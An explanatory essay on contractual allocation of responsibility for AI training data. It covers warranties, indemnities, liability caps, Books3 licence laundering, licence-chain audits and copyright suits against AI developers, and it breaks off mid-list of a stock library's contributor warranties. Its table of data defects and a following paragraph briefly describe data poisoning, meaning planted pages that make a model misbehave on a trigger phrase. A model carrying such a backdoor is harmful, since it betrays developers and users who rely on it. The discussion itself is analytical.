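# How Contracts Allocate Responsibility for AI Training Data

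## The parties, the promises and what a promise is worth

Training data is the text, images, recordings and other material from which developers build AI models. A developer seldom produces all of it. Authors write it, websites publish it, and curators (people or firms that gather and clean material into datasets) collect it, while labelling firms pay workers to annotate it or write more. The data supply chain is this sequence of parties, down to the people who use the finished model. At most steps in the chain, a contract, licence or set of website terms records what one side promises about the data and who pays if the promise is false. These documents matter because the party who discovers a fault is often several contracts away from the party who caused it.

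*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and calls the recipient downstream. Its map draws on more than 13,000 public documents and includes about 9,700 organisations and other actors. The map leaves out private deals because public documents omit them, and negotiated data contracts are usually private. Outsiders know such contracts mainly through published terms, lawyers' sample clauses and lawsuits.

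### One dataset from author to customer

Suppose a baker writes 300 articles about bread and posts them on a recipe site. The contract between them is the site's terms of service, which the baker accepted with a click. The baker promises that the articles are original and gives the site a licence to publish them, and perhaps to pass them on.

A curator then gathers articles from the recipe site and a thousand others. If the curator pays for them, the two sides sign a content licence. If the curator scrapes them (copies the pages automatically), the only possible contract is the site's terms of use, and the two sides may well disagree about whether the curator accepted them. The curator passes the collection to a developer, either free under a dataset licence or for money under a purchase agreement. A labelling firm, working under a services agreement, pays cooks to rate the model's answers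 about bread. Finally, the developer sells a supermarket chain access to the trained model under the developer's commercial terms, and the supermarket offers shoppers a cooking assistant under its own terms of use.

Data can also travel back up the supply chain. If the developer trains its next model on the shoppers' questions, the supermarket becomes a supplier of training data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises buyers of AI services to forbid this with a "no-train" clause. It also advises them to obtain an indemnity and warranties about the training data's provenance, meaning the record of where the data came from and what anyone did to it.

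The baker has a contract with the recipe site and with nobody else in the sequence.

### The terms and what they do

A warranty is a contractual promise that a stated fact is true. If the fact is false, the other party has a claim. The curator's warranty to the developer might read:

> The curator has the right to license every article in the dataset.

An attestation is a formal statement by one party that something about the data or its own conduct is true, whether or not anyone owes money if the statement is false. This makes it a wider category than a warranty. For example, a certificate attached to a free dataset can be an attestation without being a warranty.

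A firm warranty may cover less than the buyer expects. Contreras (2022), in *Representations, Warranties and Indemnification*, a textbook chapter on intellectual property contracts, reprints a 1951 case about a film story. Loew's had bought the story for $15,000 from a doctor and a novelist, who warranted that they were its sole authors and owners. Another writer, who had worked with the doctor on an earlier version, sued for a share of the money. While that suit was pending (the writer later lost), Loew's sued the sellers, arguing that they had promised a title free from reasonable doubt. The judge rejected this argument because the sellers did own the story and had not warranted that their ownership was beyond dispute. By that reasoning, a developer who defeats a groundless copyright suit has no claim under a bare warranty of ownership, even for its defence costs.

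An indemnity can fill that gap. It is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims, usually claims by outsiders:

> The curator will defend the developer against any outsider's claim that the dataset infringes copyright, and will pay the resulting damages, settlements and legal costs.

Depending on its wording, an indemnity can cover more than the firm that signed it expected. In a 2014 case that Contreras also reprints, Southern California Gas sought reimbursement for a patent settlement from Syntellect, which had supplied part of its telephone system. A patent holder had sued the gas company over the system, and the company had settled for 1.1 cents per minute of the calls in question. Syntellect objected that callers had spent 63% of those minutes waiting for or talking to a person, outside its equipment. The court made Syntellect pay the whole settlement because it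 had promised to cover "any and all" losses from actual or alleged infringement in connection with the system.

Suppliers who have learned from such cases write narrower clauses. In Contreras's sample, the buyer must give prompt notice of the claim and hand over control of the defence, and the supplier owes nothing if the infringement arose only because the buyer modified the product or combined it with something else. Developers routinely mix datasets, so a curator with that exclusion could argue at length about which source caused an infringing answer.

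A disclaimer withdraws warranties or liability:

> The dataset is provided "as is", without warranty of any kind, including any warranty of title or non-infringement.

Under American sales law, a sale of goods carries certain implied warranties unless the seller disclaims them. Contreras notes that this law does not govern licences of intellectual property, but that lawyers disclaim the same warranties in them anyway, in case a court applies the law by analogy.

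A liability cap sets the most that a party will pay under the contract:

> Neither party's total liability will exceed the fees paid in the preceding twelve months.

Besides the cap, contracts usually have a separate clause excluding indirect losses, such as the profits a buyer loses when a product fails. Contreras reports that suppliers who give an indemnity mostly agree to leave it outside the cap, and uses an example to show why some refuse. A chip designer earns $0.50 on each $500 television that contains its circuit. If a court sets patent damages at 0.5% of the television's price, the damages are $2.50 a set, five times what the designer received. A curator who sells a dataset cheaply to a very large developer has the same worry on a bigger scale.

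A knowledge qualifier limits a promise to what the promisor knew:

> To the curator's knowledge, no article in the dataset infringes any copyright.

Contreras asks whose knowledge counts (that of the engineers, the legal department or the executive who signed) and whether the promisor had a duty to check. Without that duty, a curator can honestly make this promise about a billion files without having opened any of them.

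Privity is a rule of law rather than a clause. With exceptions, only the parties to a contract can enforce it or be bound by it. Drafters often restate the rule:

> No one except the curator and the developer may enforce this agreement.

So the supermarket cannot sue on the curator's warranty, and the baker cannot enforce the developer's promise to delete articles on request if the developer made it only to the curator. The baker can still sue the developer for infringing copyright, because copyright binds people who have no contract with the owner. Privity only prevents someone from enforcing a contract they are not party to. The supermarket must therefore claim from the developer, the developer from the curator, and so on up the chain, and each contract may have its own exclusions. Forrest and Gressel, in *Indemnification Issues in the AI Space*, a law firm's podcast, describe a related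 problem. When one company has tuned another company's model, the buyer's indemnity may cover only the underlying model or only the tuning.

A flow-down clause tries to carry a promise past the next link by obliging a party to impose the same duties on its own suppliers or customers:

> The curator will obtain from every website a written promise no weaker than those in this agreement.

By itself, this gives only the curator a claim against the recipe site. The developer still has to trust that the curator asked.

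These terms all allocate duties and losses among the parties who sign, but they do not settle a firm's legal position with the state. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) observes that a contract cannot override the role that the facts and the European Union's AI Act assign to a company.

### How much risk a promise moves

Suppose the developer faces a 5% chance of a $50 million copyright claim over the curator's dataset. Its expected loss, the probability times the amount, is $2.5 million. The curator gives an indemnity. If *p* is the chance of the claim, *L* its size, *C* the cap and *A* what the curator can actually pay, the indemnity moves

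*p* × min(*L*, *C*, *A*)

of expected loss from the developer to the curator. The smallest of the three amounts decides the result.

| The curator's promise and means | Most it would pay | Expected loss moved | Expected loss left with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | $0 | $0 | $2,500,000 |
| No cap, ample assets | $50,000,000 | $2,500,000 | $0 |
| Capped at $2 million in fees, ample assets | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | $2,400,000 |
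| Capped at $2 million in fees, assets of $500,000 | $500,000 | $25,000 | $2,475,000 |
| No cap, assets of $500,000 | $500,000 | $25,000 | $2,475,000 |

The capped indemnity shifts 4% of the risk, or 1% if the curator has only $500,000. The last two rows are equal, so a developer gains nothing by removing the cap from the indemnity of a supplier with little money.

Even these figures overstate what the indemnity is worth, because they assume that it applies whenever a claim arrives. If there is an even chance that an exclusion or missed notice defeats it, the $25,000 falls to $12,500. A curator can also sell the same dataset many times. If ten developers bought it and the same rights holder sues all ten, the $500,000 must cover ten claims. Each developer can then expect $50,000 at most, and the indemnity transfers $2,500 of each developer's $2.5 million risk.

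### Suppliers who cannot pay

The economist Steven Shavell gave this difficulty its usual name in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which studies parties who can cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000. Such people therefore engage in risky activities too often and take too little care when they do.

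In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* is the loss if an accident happens. The efficient level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. Suppose a party is indifferent to risk and must pay for any accident it causes, but owns only *A*, which is less than *L*. It will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*A* instead, and if *A* is small enough it will take no care at all. Shavell's model concerns accidents between strangers, but the same calculation applies to a supplier considering a warranty, and a liability cap affects a rich supplier's level of care much as limited assets would.

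In the model, the curator could spend $22,000 to trace the origin of its articles and cut the chance of the claim from 5% to 1%. That would remove $2 million of expected loss from the supply chain as a whole. A wealthy curator with a $2 million cap would save $80,000, so it runs the check. The curator with $500,000 would save only $20,000, which is less than the check costs, so it doesn't run it.

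Shavell found the problem milder under a negligence rule, where a party that took proper care owes nothing, than under strict liability, where it pays regardless. Something similar ought to hold for contracts. Suppose the poor curator promises only that it has traced every article, not that every article is clean. It then faces an expected bill of $25,000 if it skips the work and none if it does the work, so it has reason to spend the $22,000 that the work costs. A promise about conduct can therefore lead a poor supplier to take more care than a promise about results would, provided that somebody can verify the conduct afterwards. The developer still bears whatever risk remains after an honest check.

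Insurance is the other standard remedy. Contreras notes that universities often require it when they license patents to start-up companies, and a sample clause in the chapter sets a minimum of $5 million per occurrence. A supplier with few assets may not buy insurance unless it has to, because much of the premium would cover losses it would never have borne. For Shavell's party with $30,000, that share would be seven-tenths of the premium for full cover. But Shavell (2005) warned in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory insurance can shut out parties with few assets. A small archive with good records might then lose its market to a large firm whose records are worse. Shavell also warned that insurance weakens the incentive to take care when the insurer cannot observe how much care the insured takes.

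### Sellers who know more, and sellers who know nothing

The classic explanation of why anyone would sell a warranty comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which examines markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. In its example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers decline. If the price falls, owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, and no price clears the market.

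A dataset's curator, like a used car's seller, knows more about the product than the buyer does. The curator knows which sites it copied and how carefully it filtered them, while the developer sees only a very large body of text. Akerlof names guarantees as an obvious remedy because they place the risk on the seller. A guarantee is cheaper to offer when the data is clean, so offering one is evidence of clean data. That evidence is weak, however, if a seller of doubtful data would have little to lose, because a company with $500,000 can sign the same uncapped indemnity as a company with $5 billion.

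Akerlof also assumes that the seller knows the quality of the goods, which a seller of scraped data may not. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, coined the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm cannot see along its own supply chain. A firm generally knows the parties it deals with directly and perhaps those one step further away, but often no others. The paper is mainly about AI sold as an online service, but it also covers data collection and labelling. In the bread example, the supermarket knows the developer and may know of the curator, but the recipe site and the baker are beyond its horizon. The curator knows the site but cannot tell whether the baker copied the articles from a cookbook.

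If no party to the transaction has the relevant information about the data, a warranty cannot disclose it. The warranty is then closer to an insurance policy from a firm that has not priced the risk. Flow-down clauses and provenance records are meant to let the parties see further along the supply chain, but not every customer has the bargaining power to demand them. Cobbe and colleagues observe that AI service providers typically offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts and disclaim liability for what happens through the use of their services. A supermarket chain may be able to negotiate these terms when a corner shop has to accept them.

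### Who should carry the loss

One influential view in law and economics places a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The view goes back to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. According to Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), his 1970 book argued that, justice aside, accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of their prevention, insurance and administration. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) wrote in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that costs should go to the party or activity that "can most cheaply avoid them". When nobody knows which party that is, they would put the costs on whoever can most easily bargain with the others to get the cheap precaution taken.

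The upstream supplier is the usual candidate to bear the risk over rights in data. Contreras quotes the law professor Michael Meurer on the traditional rule for patents, which is that the upstream firm should bear the risk because it is best able to avoid infringement. The baker knows without checking whether the articles are the baker's own work. Yet the baker cannot pay $50 million, so a rule that assigns the risk to whoever can most easily prevent infringement may pick a party ruled out under Shavell's argument. Under the fallback, the risk then goes to the developer, which can pay and buys from enough suppliers to make checking a condition of purchase.

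Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa raise a more technical objection in *Least-Cost Avoidance*. They show that the rule can fail when either of two parties could prevent an accident but neither can see what prevention would cost the other, because they cannot work out in advance which of them a court will hold responsible. Firms on opposite sides of an accountability horizon are often in that position. A contract can help by naming the responsible party beforehand, but only for parties who have a contract with each other.

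### Four ways for data to be defective

The cheapest precaution, and the usefulness of each contract term, depend on what is wrong with the data. Four defects need separate treatment.

| Defect | Example | Who suffers | Is that person a party to the contracts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rights | The dataset holds articles that nobody had permission to copy, or private details that nobody had permission to use | The author, or the person whom the details describe | Sometimes to the first contract, rarely to any later one |
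| Content illegal to possess | A collection of scraped images includes photographs of child sexual abuse | The child in the photograph | No |
| Poisoned data | Someone plants pages that make the trained model misbehave when it meets a certain phrase | The developer, its customers and their users, sometimes bystanders | Developer, customer and user each have a contract with their neighbour; bystanders have none |
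| Hazardous data | Lawfully published research helps a model to give advice on making a pathogen more dangerous | Potentially anyone | No |

Missing rights are the data problem that contract lawyers know best. The injured person is an identifiable owner with a legal claim, so an indemnity against outsiders' claims fits well, and AI companies offer many business customers indemnities against copyright suits. The baker who posted articles on the recipe site had agreed to its terms, but the writers whose books are in Books3, a collection of pirated books on which several developers trained language models, had no contract with the person who compiled it.

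Anyone who keeps content that is illegal to possess, such as child sexual abuse material, may be committing a crime, whatever the supplier warranted. An indemnity can repay a developer for lawyers and for rebuilding a dataset, but it cannot transfer a criminal conviction to the supplier. It also pays the developer rather than the child in the material, who wants every copy deleted. Because the child is not a party to any contract in the supply chain, the doctrine of privity prevents the child from enforcing a promise to delete those copies.

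Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion of data meant to change how a model trained on it behaves. A party to the contract is often the first to be harmed, which ought to make a warranty more useful. But an indemnity limited to outsiders' claims does not cover a developer's cost of retraining its own model, and an exclusion of indirect losses may prevent the developer from recovering much of its other loss. The closest established term is the warranty that software contains no viruses or other malicious code. Contreras describes how the two sides negotiate it. The supplier wants a knowledge qualifier, since strangers may have introduced the code, and wants the warranty to cover only the software's condition at delivery. The buyer replies that the supplier is better placed to scan for malicious code. Under a delivery-date warranty, the buyer must prove that the software was infected before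 installation, which Contreras thinks could be difficult. A developer that blends many sources before training would also have to prove which source contained the poisoned data.

Hazardous data is data that is lawful to hold but could give a model dangerous abilities. Suppose a publisher licenses a set of virology papers to the developer. It owns the rights, the papers contain no private details, and nobody has tampered with them, so every ordinary warranty is true. If the model later helps someone cause an outbreak, the publisher has broken no promise, and the people who fall ill have no contract with anyone. A seller would probably refuse to warrant that the data is harmless. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) expects AI providers to resist promises about systems that act on their own, because unwanted actions are so unpredictable, and a publisher is even less able to predict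 what a model will do with its papers. The developer can at least test the finished model, so the publisher can ask for a promise from buyer to seller that the developer will do so and will restrict who may use the data.

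## Books3 and the licences on open datasets

The curator in the bread example had a contract with its buyer, but many real language models were trained on datasets that came with a licence label on a download page instead of a negotiated contract. Books3, the collection of pirated books, is the best documented of these because authors have sued several companies over it, and the lawsuits show how the companies obtained it.

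### From a pirate library to an MIT label

Shawn Presser, an independent programmer, announced Books3 on Twitter in October 2020. The dataset held the text of 196,640 books from Bibliotik, a pirate library. Presser had reduced each book to plain text and a filename, which suits language model training but leaves out most of what a library catalogue would record.

At the end of 2020, the research group EleutherAI included Books3 in The Pile, a free dataset for training language models with about 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources. A copy of Books3 was also posted on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing datasets and models. Jewitt, Li and colleagues report in *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) that Books3 circulated under an MIT licence label.

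The MIT licence is a notice of fewer than 200 words that programmers attach to software they have written. It allows anyone to use, copy, change and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice and the licence text with every copy. But only a copyright owner, or someone acting for the owner, can give that permission. The people who put the MIT label on Books3 did not own the books, so the label did not give anyone permission to use them.

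Groups that built later collections accepted the licence label without checking it. In 2023 the company Together and several partners published RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data Meta had described for its LLaMA model, and included Books3 in it. RedPajama's page on Hugging Face referred users to the licences of its component datasets, which for most of the books meant the licence on the Hugging Face copy of Books3. The chip company Cerebras then removed duplicates from RedPajama and published the result as SlimPajama, so a developer could now train on Books3 without downloading anything by that name.

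Developers released the models under new terms. Meta, for example, released LLaMA under a licence for non-commercial research. Jewitt and colleagues use the term licence laundering for the loss or replacement of licence terms as data moves along the supply chain, and they find it twice in the history of Books3. Books that came with no licence were given an MIT label. Model developers then replaced that label with their own licences, so a company that used one of the models saw only the developer's licence.

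In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, an organisation of copyright owners, forced the withdrawal of Books3, but this did not remove the copies that developers already had.

### What an open licence promises

Even a correct MIT label would not have been a warranty, because the licence provides the work "as is" and excludes all warranties, including any warranty of non-infringement. The Apache 2.0 licence, which is also common on datasets, has a similar clause that covers title as well. If someone labels a dataset MIT in good faith and a tenth of the files turn out to belong to other people, those owners can sue a developer who copied the files. The developer has no claim under the licence against the person who applied the label.

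Creative Commons licences are common on text and images. Under version 1.0, from 2002, the licensor warranted that, to the best of its knowledge "after reasonable inquiry", it had secured the necessary rights. This limited the warranty to what the licensor knew but also required the licensor to check, which answers one of the questions Contreras raises about knowledge qualifiers. Creative Commons dropped the warranty from version 2.0 in 2004. People who give their work away earn nothing to offset the risk of a claim, so understandably few of them would want to give such a warranty.

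An "as is" clause covers more than copyright. A developer who takes a free dataset under one also has no promise that the files are clear of poisoned text or material that is illegal to possess.

Hugging Face's terms of service hold uploaders responsible for what they post and have them warrant to Hugging Face that they own it or otherwise have the right to provide it. A developer who downloads the dataset is not a party to that warranty, so the rule of privity will normally prevent the developer from enforcing it. Hugging Face can take the files down, but it has little reason to sue an uploader on the developer's behalf.

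### How far licence terms travel

Books3 does not appear to be an isolated case. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers, traced the origins of more than 1,800 text datasets. It reported licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50% on popular hosting sites. The Initiative's researchers also wrote of licence laundering, which *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) explains as a platform listing a dataset under more permissive terms than its creators intended.

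That work concentrated on datasets. *Don't Trust the Label*, a July 2026 audit by software researchers at Queen's University in Canada, followed licences through to finished software. It traced chains from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model trained on it, and then to an application on GitHub, where programmers publish code. The researchers linked datasets to models through the training data that model publishers list on Hugging Face. To link models to applications, they searched GitHub for programs that mention a model and analysed the code to confirm that the programs use it. They identified each application's licence with a scanning tool.

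This produced 294,012 candidate chains. The team removed 29,581 in which no application used the model directly, and another 32,161 in which at least one item's licence fitted none of the team's categories. That left 232,270 chains containing 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications.

In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item has no declared licence. Users further down the chain seldom see the gap, because 88.8% of the chains that start from an unlicensed dataset lead to a model with a definite licence. The top tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases where a model has a licence but its dataset does not. Chains from the Pile, one of these datasets, reach 2,139 applications.

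In the remaining 87,639 chains, every item declares a licence, but 37.5% of these chains lose at least one category of terms between dataset and application. Permissive terms, such as those of the MIT licence, reach the application in 95.1% of cases, while every category with heavier obligations does so in under 7%. Share-alike terms, which require adaptations to carry the same licence, appear at the start of 15,678 chains and reach the application in 739. The dataset made from Wikipedia carries two licences of this kind, and both reach the application in only 86 of its 4,849 chains.

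Some of the lost terms concern dangerous uses rather than copyright. Licences written for machine learning often forbid uses such as surveillance. They are kept in 55.8% of the steps from dataset to model, but in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a licence. Of the 321 applications that use it and declare their own licence, 314 declare a different type. A curator who relies on such a restriction to control hazardous data should expect it to disappear from the licence labels before it reaches the people it was meant to restrain.

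The 95.1% for permissive terms is weak evidence that application developers check dataset licences. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit by the same team, found that 90.6% of the licences in its GitHub sample were permissive. A developer who never looked at the dataset's licence would therefore match a permissive one about nine times in ten. Ignoring the dataset's licence would also explain why other terms disappear.

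Dropping a licence term is not always a breach, either. An application's licence covers the programmer's own code, and the program may download the model from Hugging Face when it runs instead of including a copy. Lawyers also disagree about whether a dataset's licence applies to a model trained on the data. If the training is fair use, the American defence that permits some copying without permission, the developer needs no licence for it. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that they track licence labels, not legal status.

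Counting chains also gives popular items a lot of weight. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which measures how similar two sentences are, has 21 listed training datasets, and 1,656 applications use it. If every combination passed the filters, this model accounts for 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total. Nine of its datasets have no licence, so it would also account for at least a tenth of the chains with a gap.

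The audit's most serious limit is that it can trace only the models that declare their training data, which are 7.1% of those on Hugging Face (136,890 of 1,922,385 in August 2025). Jewitt and colleagues say they cannot tell whether publishers who list their data are more or less careful than others. The sample also favours popular models. The 62.3% figure therefore applies to the best-documented part of open AI, and nobody has a comparable figure for the rest.

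The team's February 2026 audit, *Permissive-Washing*, tested the simpler question of whether items with a permissive label include the documents the licence requires. It took chains in which the dataset, model and application all carried an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label (BSD is a similar short licence) and scanned each item for the licence text and a copyright notice.

| Item | Number checked | Has the full licence text | Has a copyright notice | Has both |
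|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

96.5% of the permissively labelled datasets lack the licence text. Large organisations did no better than hobbyists. Of 462 items from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, seven had both documents. Jewitt and colleagues attribute much of the difference between datasets and applications to the websites that host them. GitHub projects customarily keep a licence file beside the code, while Hugging Face users mostly put the licence on the description page. Hugging Face requires the file but does not enforce the requirement.

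Jewitt and colleagues argue that a user who never received the licence text cannot pass it on, and may therefore be copying outside what the licence permits. An owner who chose the MIT label would probably struggle to win that argument against a user who relied on the label. The missing copyright notice seems more serious, because without it a user cannot easily find out who claims to own the data or whether that person was entitled to license it. Even complete notices are rarely passed on. Of 2,104 links from a fully documented model to an application, 121 preserved the model's notice.

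### Who paid for the pirated books

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has made the largest payment over pirated training data. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) describes how the company built its collection. One of its co-founders downloaded all 196,640 Books3 files in early 2021. Anthropic took about five million more files from the pirate library LibGen that June, and at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), in July 2022.

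Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not (Publishers Weekly, *Judge Rules Class Action Suit Against Anthropic Can Proceed*, 2025). Alsup wrote in the *Order on Fair Use* that Anthropic had grown wary of training on pirated books "for legal reasons" but had kept them.

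The authors then asked to sue on behalf of everyone whose books Anthropic had taken. They proposed one class for Books3 and another for LibGen and PiLiMi, and Alsup allowed only the second. LibGen came with a catalogue that gave each book's title, author and ISBN (the standard number that identifies a published book), along with a code for checking the file. Books3 had less metadata and more incomplete files, so Alsup concluded that identifying its titles and authors would be too difficult. Poor provenance records can thus protect the company that holds the data, because they can prevent the books' owners from suing as a group.

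Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the class consists of the owners of 482,460 listed works, who receive about $3,000 for each work before fees and costs. To be listed, a book had to be in Anthropic's copies of LibGen or PiLiMi, have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number, and have a timely copyright registration. The owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by April 2026.

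*Don't Trust the Label* presents this settlement as the cost of laundering Books3, but the owner of a book that was only in Books3 gets nothing from the settlement. Many books were in more than one collection. Anthropic's expert tested 82 popular titles and found at least 65 of them in each of the three collections. But one of the books the plaintiffs sued over, Kirk Wallace Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*, appears in the court's list of downloads only under Books3.

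The settlement leaves claims over unlisted works intact, so their owners may still sue, but only individually and within copyright law's three-year time limit. For listed works, class members gave up their claims over past copying in general, so an owner whose book was in both LibGen and Books3 has probably been paid once for both copies.

In the settlement, Anthropic also attested that none of its commercially released language models had LibGen or PiLiMi material in their training data. The attestation, as the court quotes it, does not mention Books3. The authors' lawyers explained in Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that the $1.5 billion bought Anthropic no licence for future training, and that authors kept any claims over what its models produce.

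### Companies that took Books3 second-hand

Anthropic downloaded Books3 directly, while other defendants are accused of taking it inside another dataset. The clearest example is *Hendrix v Apple* (2025), in which the complaint alleged that Apple had trained its OpenELM models on Books3. According to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Hit With Copyright Class Action Over Pirated Books Dataset* (2025), the plaintiffs relied on Apple's own statement that it had used RedPajama, and on a Hugging Face page that listed Books3 among RedPajama's contents until April 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Accused of AI Copyright Infringement by SUNY Professors* (2025) reports that two professors brought another proposed class action in October 2025. A company that had disclosed nothing about its data would have been harder to sue, which may help to explain why training data is declared for so few models on Hugging Face.

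In its answer, filed in March, Apple (2026) admitted that it had trained OpenELM on the "Books" part of RedPajama, and that RedPajama had included a dataset sometimes called Books3. It stressed that OpenELM is a non-commercial research model and is not part of Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on its phones and computers. Apple said it lacked the knowledge to admit or deny anything about how Presser compiled the books. This looks like the accountability horizon that Cobbe and colleagues describe, although lawyers routinely plead a lack of knowledge, and Apple does so dozens of times in its answer.

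Apple's main defence is fair use. Apple also pleads that its use was "validly licensed by express or implied license", without identifying the licence. The MIT label cannot have licensed Apple's use unless whoever applied it had authority from the authors.

The suit against Nvidia concerns The Pile. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) reports that Judge Jon Tigar ruled in May that three authors had plausibly alleged that Nvidia trained a model called Megatron 345M on a dataset containing their books. Tigar also let them continue with a claim of contributory infringement, which means helping someone else to infringe. He dismissed a claim of vicarious infringement, which means profiting from infringement that one could have stopped. The three authors say that Nvidia gave its customers scripts for downloading The Pile. If they win on that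 point, a company could be liable for passing on a dataset as well as for training on it.

A court at first dismissed the case against Databricks, whose subsidiary MosaicML trained models on RedPajama. The authors suing Databricks then found more evidence in discovery, when each side must hand over documents, and filed an amended complaint. Judge Charles Breyer refused to dismiss it in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors' AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

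Breyer also has the Salesforce case, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) listed as open in May. The authors suing Salesforce allege that it trained its XGen models on RedPajama and The Pile. In *Lyon v. Adobe*, the alleged route runs from Books3 to RedPajama, then to SlimPajama, and then to a small Adobe model called SlimLM. The August edition of the same tracker, *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026), listed that suit and two others against Adobe.

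Meta, which used Books3 for the first LLaMA, has come closest to a final result. A judge ruled in 2025 that its training was fair use. In the lecture slides *AI Copyright*, Contreras (2026) attributes that outcome to the weak case built by the authors' lawyers, and reads the decision to mean that such training will usually not be fair use. As of July 2026 the court had scheduled a trial on other issues.

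If any of these companies loses, the dataset's licence label could still affect the damages. American copyright law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each registered work, and reserves the top of that range for wilful infringement. The minimum falls to $200 if the infringer did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was infringing. For 100,000 works, the minimum would be $20 million for an innocent infringer and $75 million for an ordinary one, while a wilful infringer could owe up to $15 billion. A developer could cite the MIT label as evidence of good faith. The authors would reply that the Hugging Face page named Books3, and that anyone could have looked up the name and found out where the books came from.

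### Claims against a curator

A company that loses might try to make a curator share the cost, but Apple's answer contains no claim against Presser, EleutherAI or Together. Federal procedure allows a defendant to bring an outsider into the case, although after the first 14 days it needs the court's permission. Finding a legal ground for the claim is harder.

A claim by Apple for breach of warranty looks hopeless, because Apple paid nothing for RedPajama and the books came "as is" under the MIT label. The curator also gave no indemnity, so it took on none of the risk, however rich it is. Apple cannot rely on any warranty that an uploader gave to Hugging Face, because that warranty belongs to Hugging Face.

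Apple could instead argue that a curator had misled it about the rights in the books. It would normally have to show that it had relied on the label and that the reliance was reasonable. RedPajama's page named Books3 as a source and referred users elsewhere for the licence, so it is hard to see what false statement Together made. Apple would have a better case against whoever put the MIT label on the Hugging Face copy. But a company with Apple's legal department would find it awkward to argue that it trusted an anonymous-looking label on nearly 200,000 commercial books.

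Another possibility is contribution, a rule under which one wrongdoer can make another pay part of the damages. The Copyright Act contains no such rule for infringers, so a court would have to supply one. Contribution would at least avoid the problem of privity, because it depends on the defendants' shared liability to the author, not on any promise between them.

Authors need no contract to sue a curator, because copying the books was itself an infringement. In 2023 a group of authors sued EleutherAI, alongside Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg, but soon dropped EleutherAI from the case. Money is one likely reason. At the $3,000 per work that Anthropic paid, Books3 would cost $590 million if every title qualified, and an independent programmer or a small research group could pay only a small fraction of that. Together, which sells computing services to AI developers, has much more money, though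 still far less than Apple or Nvidia.

Presser knew where the books came from, and a developer could easily have found out by reading the dataset's documentation before using it. *Don't Trust the Label* advises developers to look up the licence of every training dataset that a model declares, and to treat a missing declaration as a risk. It advises rights holders to back the licence with a contract or controlled access to the data rather than rely on labels alone.

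## What websites promise when they license content for training

Some large websites sell developers access to their content under contract. According to Fortune (2025), Reddit, the discussion site, has such contracts with Google and OpenAI, and sued Anthropic for allegedly using its users' comments without one. Reddit said the contracts let it protect its users, for example by enforcing their right to delete what they have written. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024) reports that a policy Reddit published in May 2024 bars licensees from using deleted posts, making posts available to law enforcement agencies, or using posts in ways that violate intellectual property rights.

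These are all duties on the buyer. It is harder to learn what the seller promises about the posts, because signed licences are seldom public and the parts that come out in lawsuits may not include those promises. For example, the legal research company Fastcase sued the AI company Alexi over a 2021 data licence, but the terms quoted in Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) also restrict what the buyer may do with the data. Stock media libraries publish more, at least about what they require from their own suppliers.

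### What contributors promise a stock library

Pond5 sells ready-made video clips, music and photographs. It belongs to the Shutterstock group, which also sells datasets for training AI. Anyone who uploads a clip must first accept a contributor agreement. Under the version that Pond5 (2025) brought into effect in January 2025, the contributor warrants that:

- the clip is original and infringes nobody's copyright, trademark, privacy or publicity rights (publicity rights let people control the commercial use of their likeness);
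- the contributor owns the clip or has permission to license it;
- it contains no virus or other mechanism that could damage or impair software;
- its caption and keywords are accurate and not misleading;
- nobody created or obtained it in breach of a law or contract.

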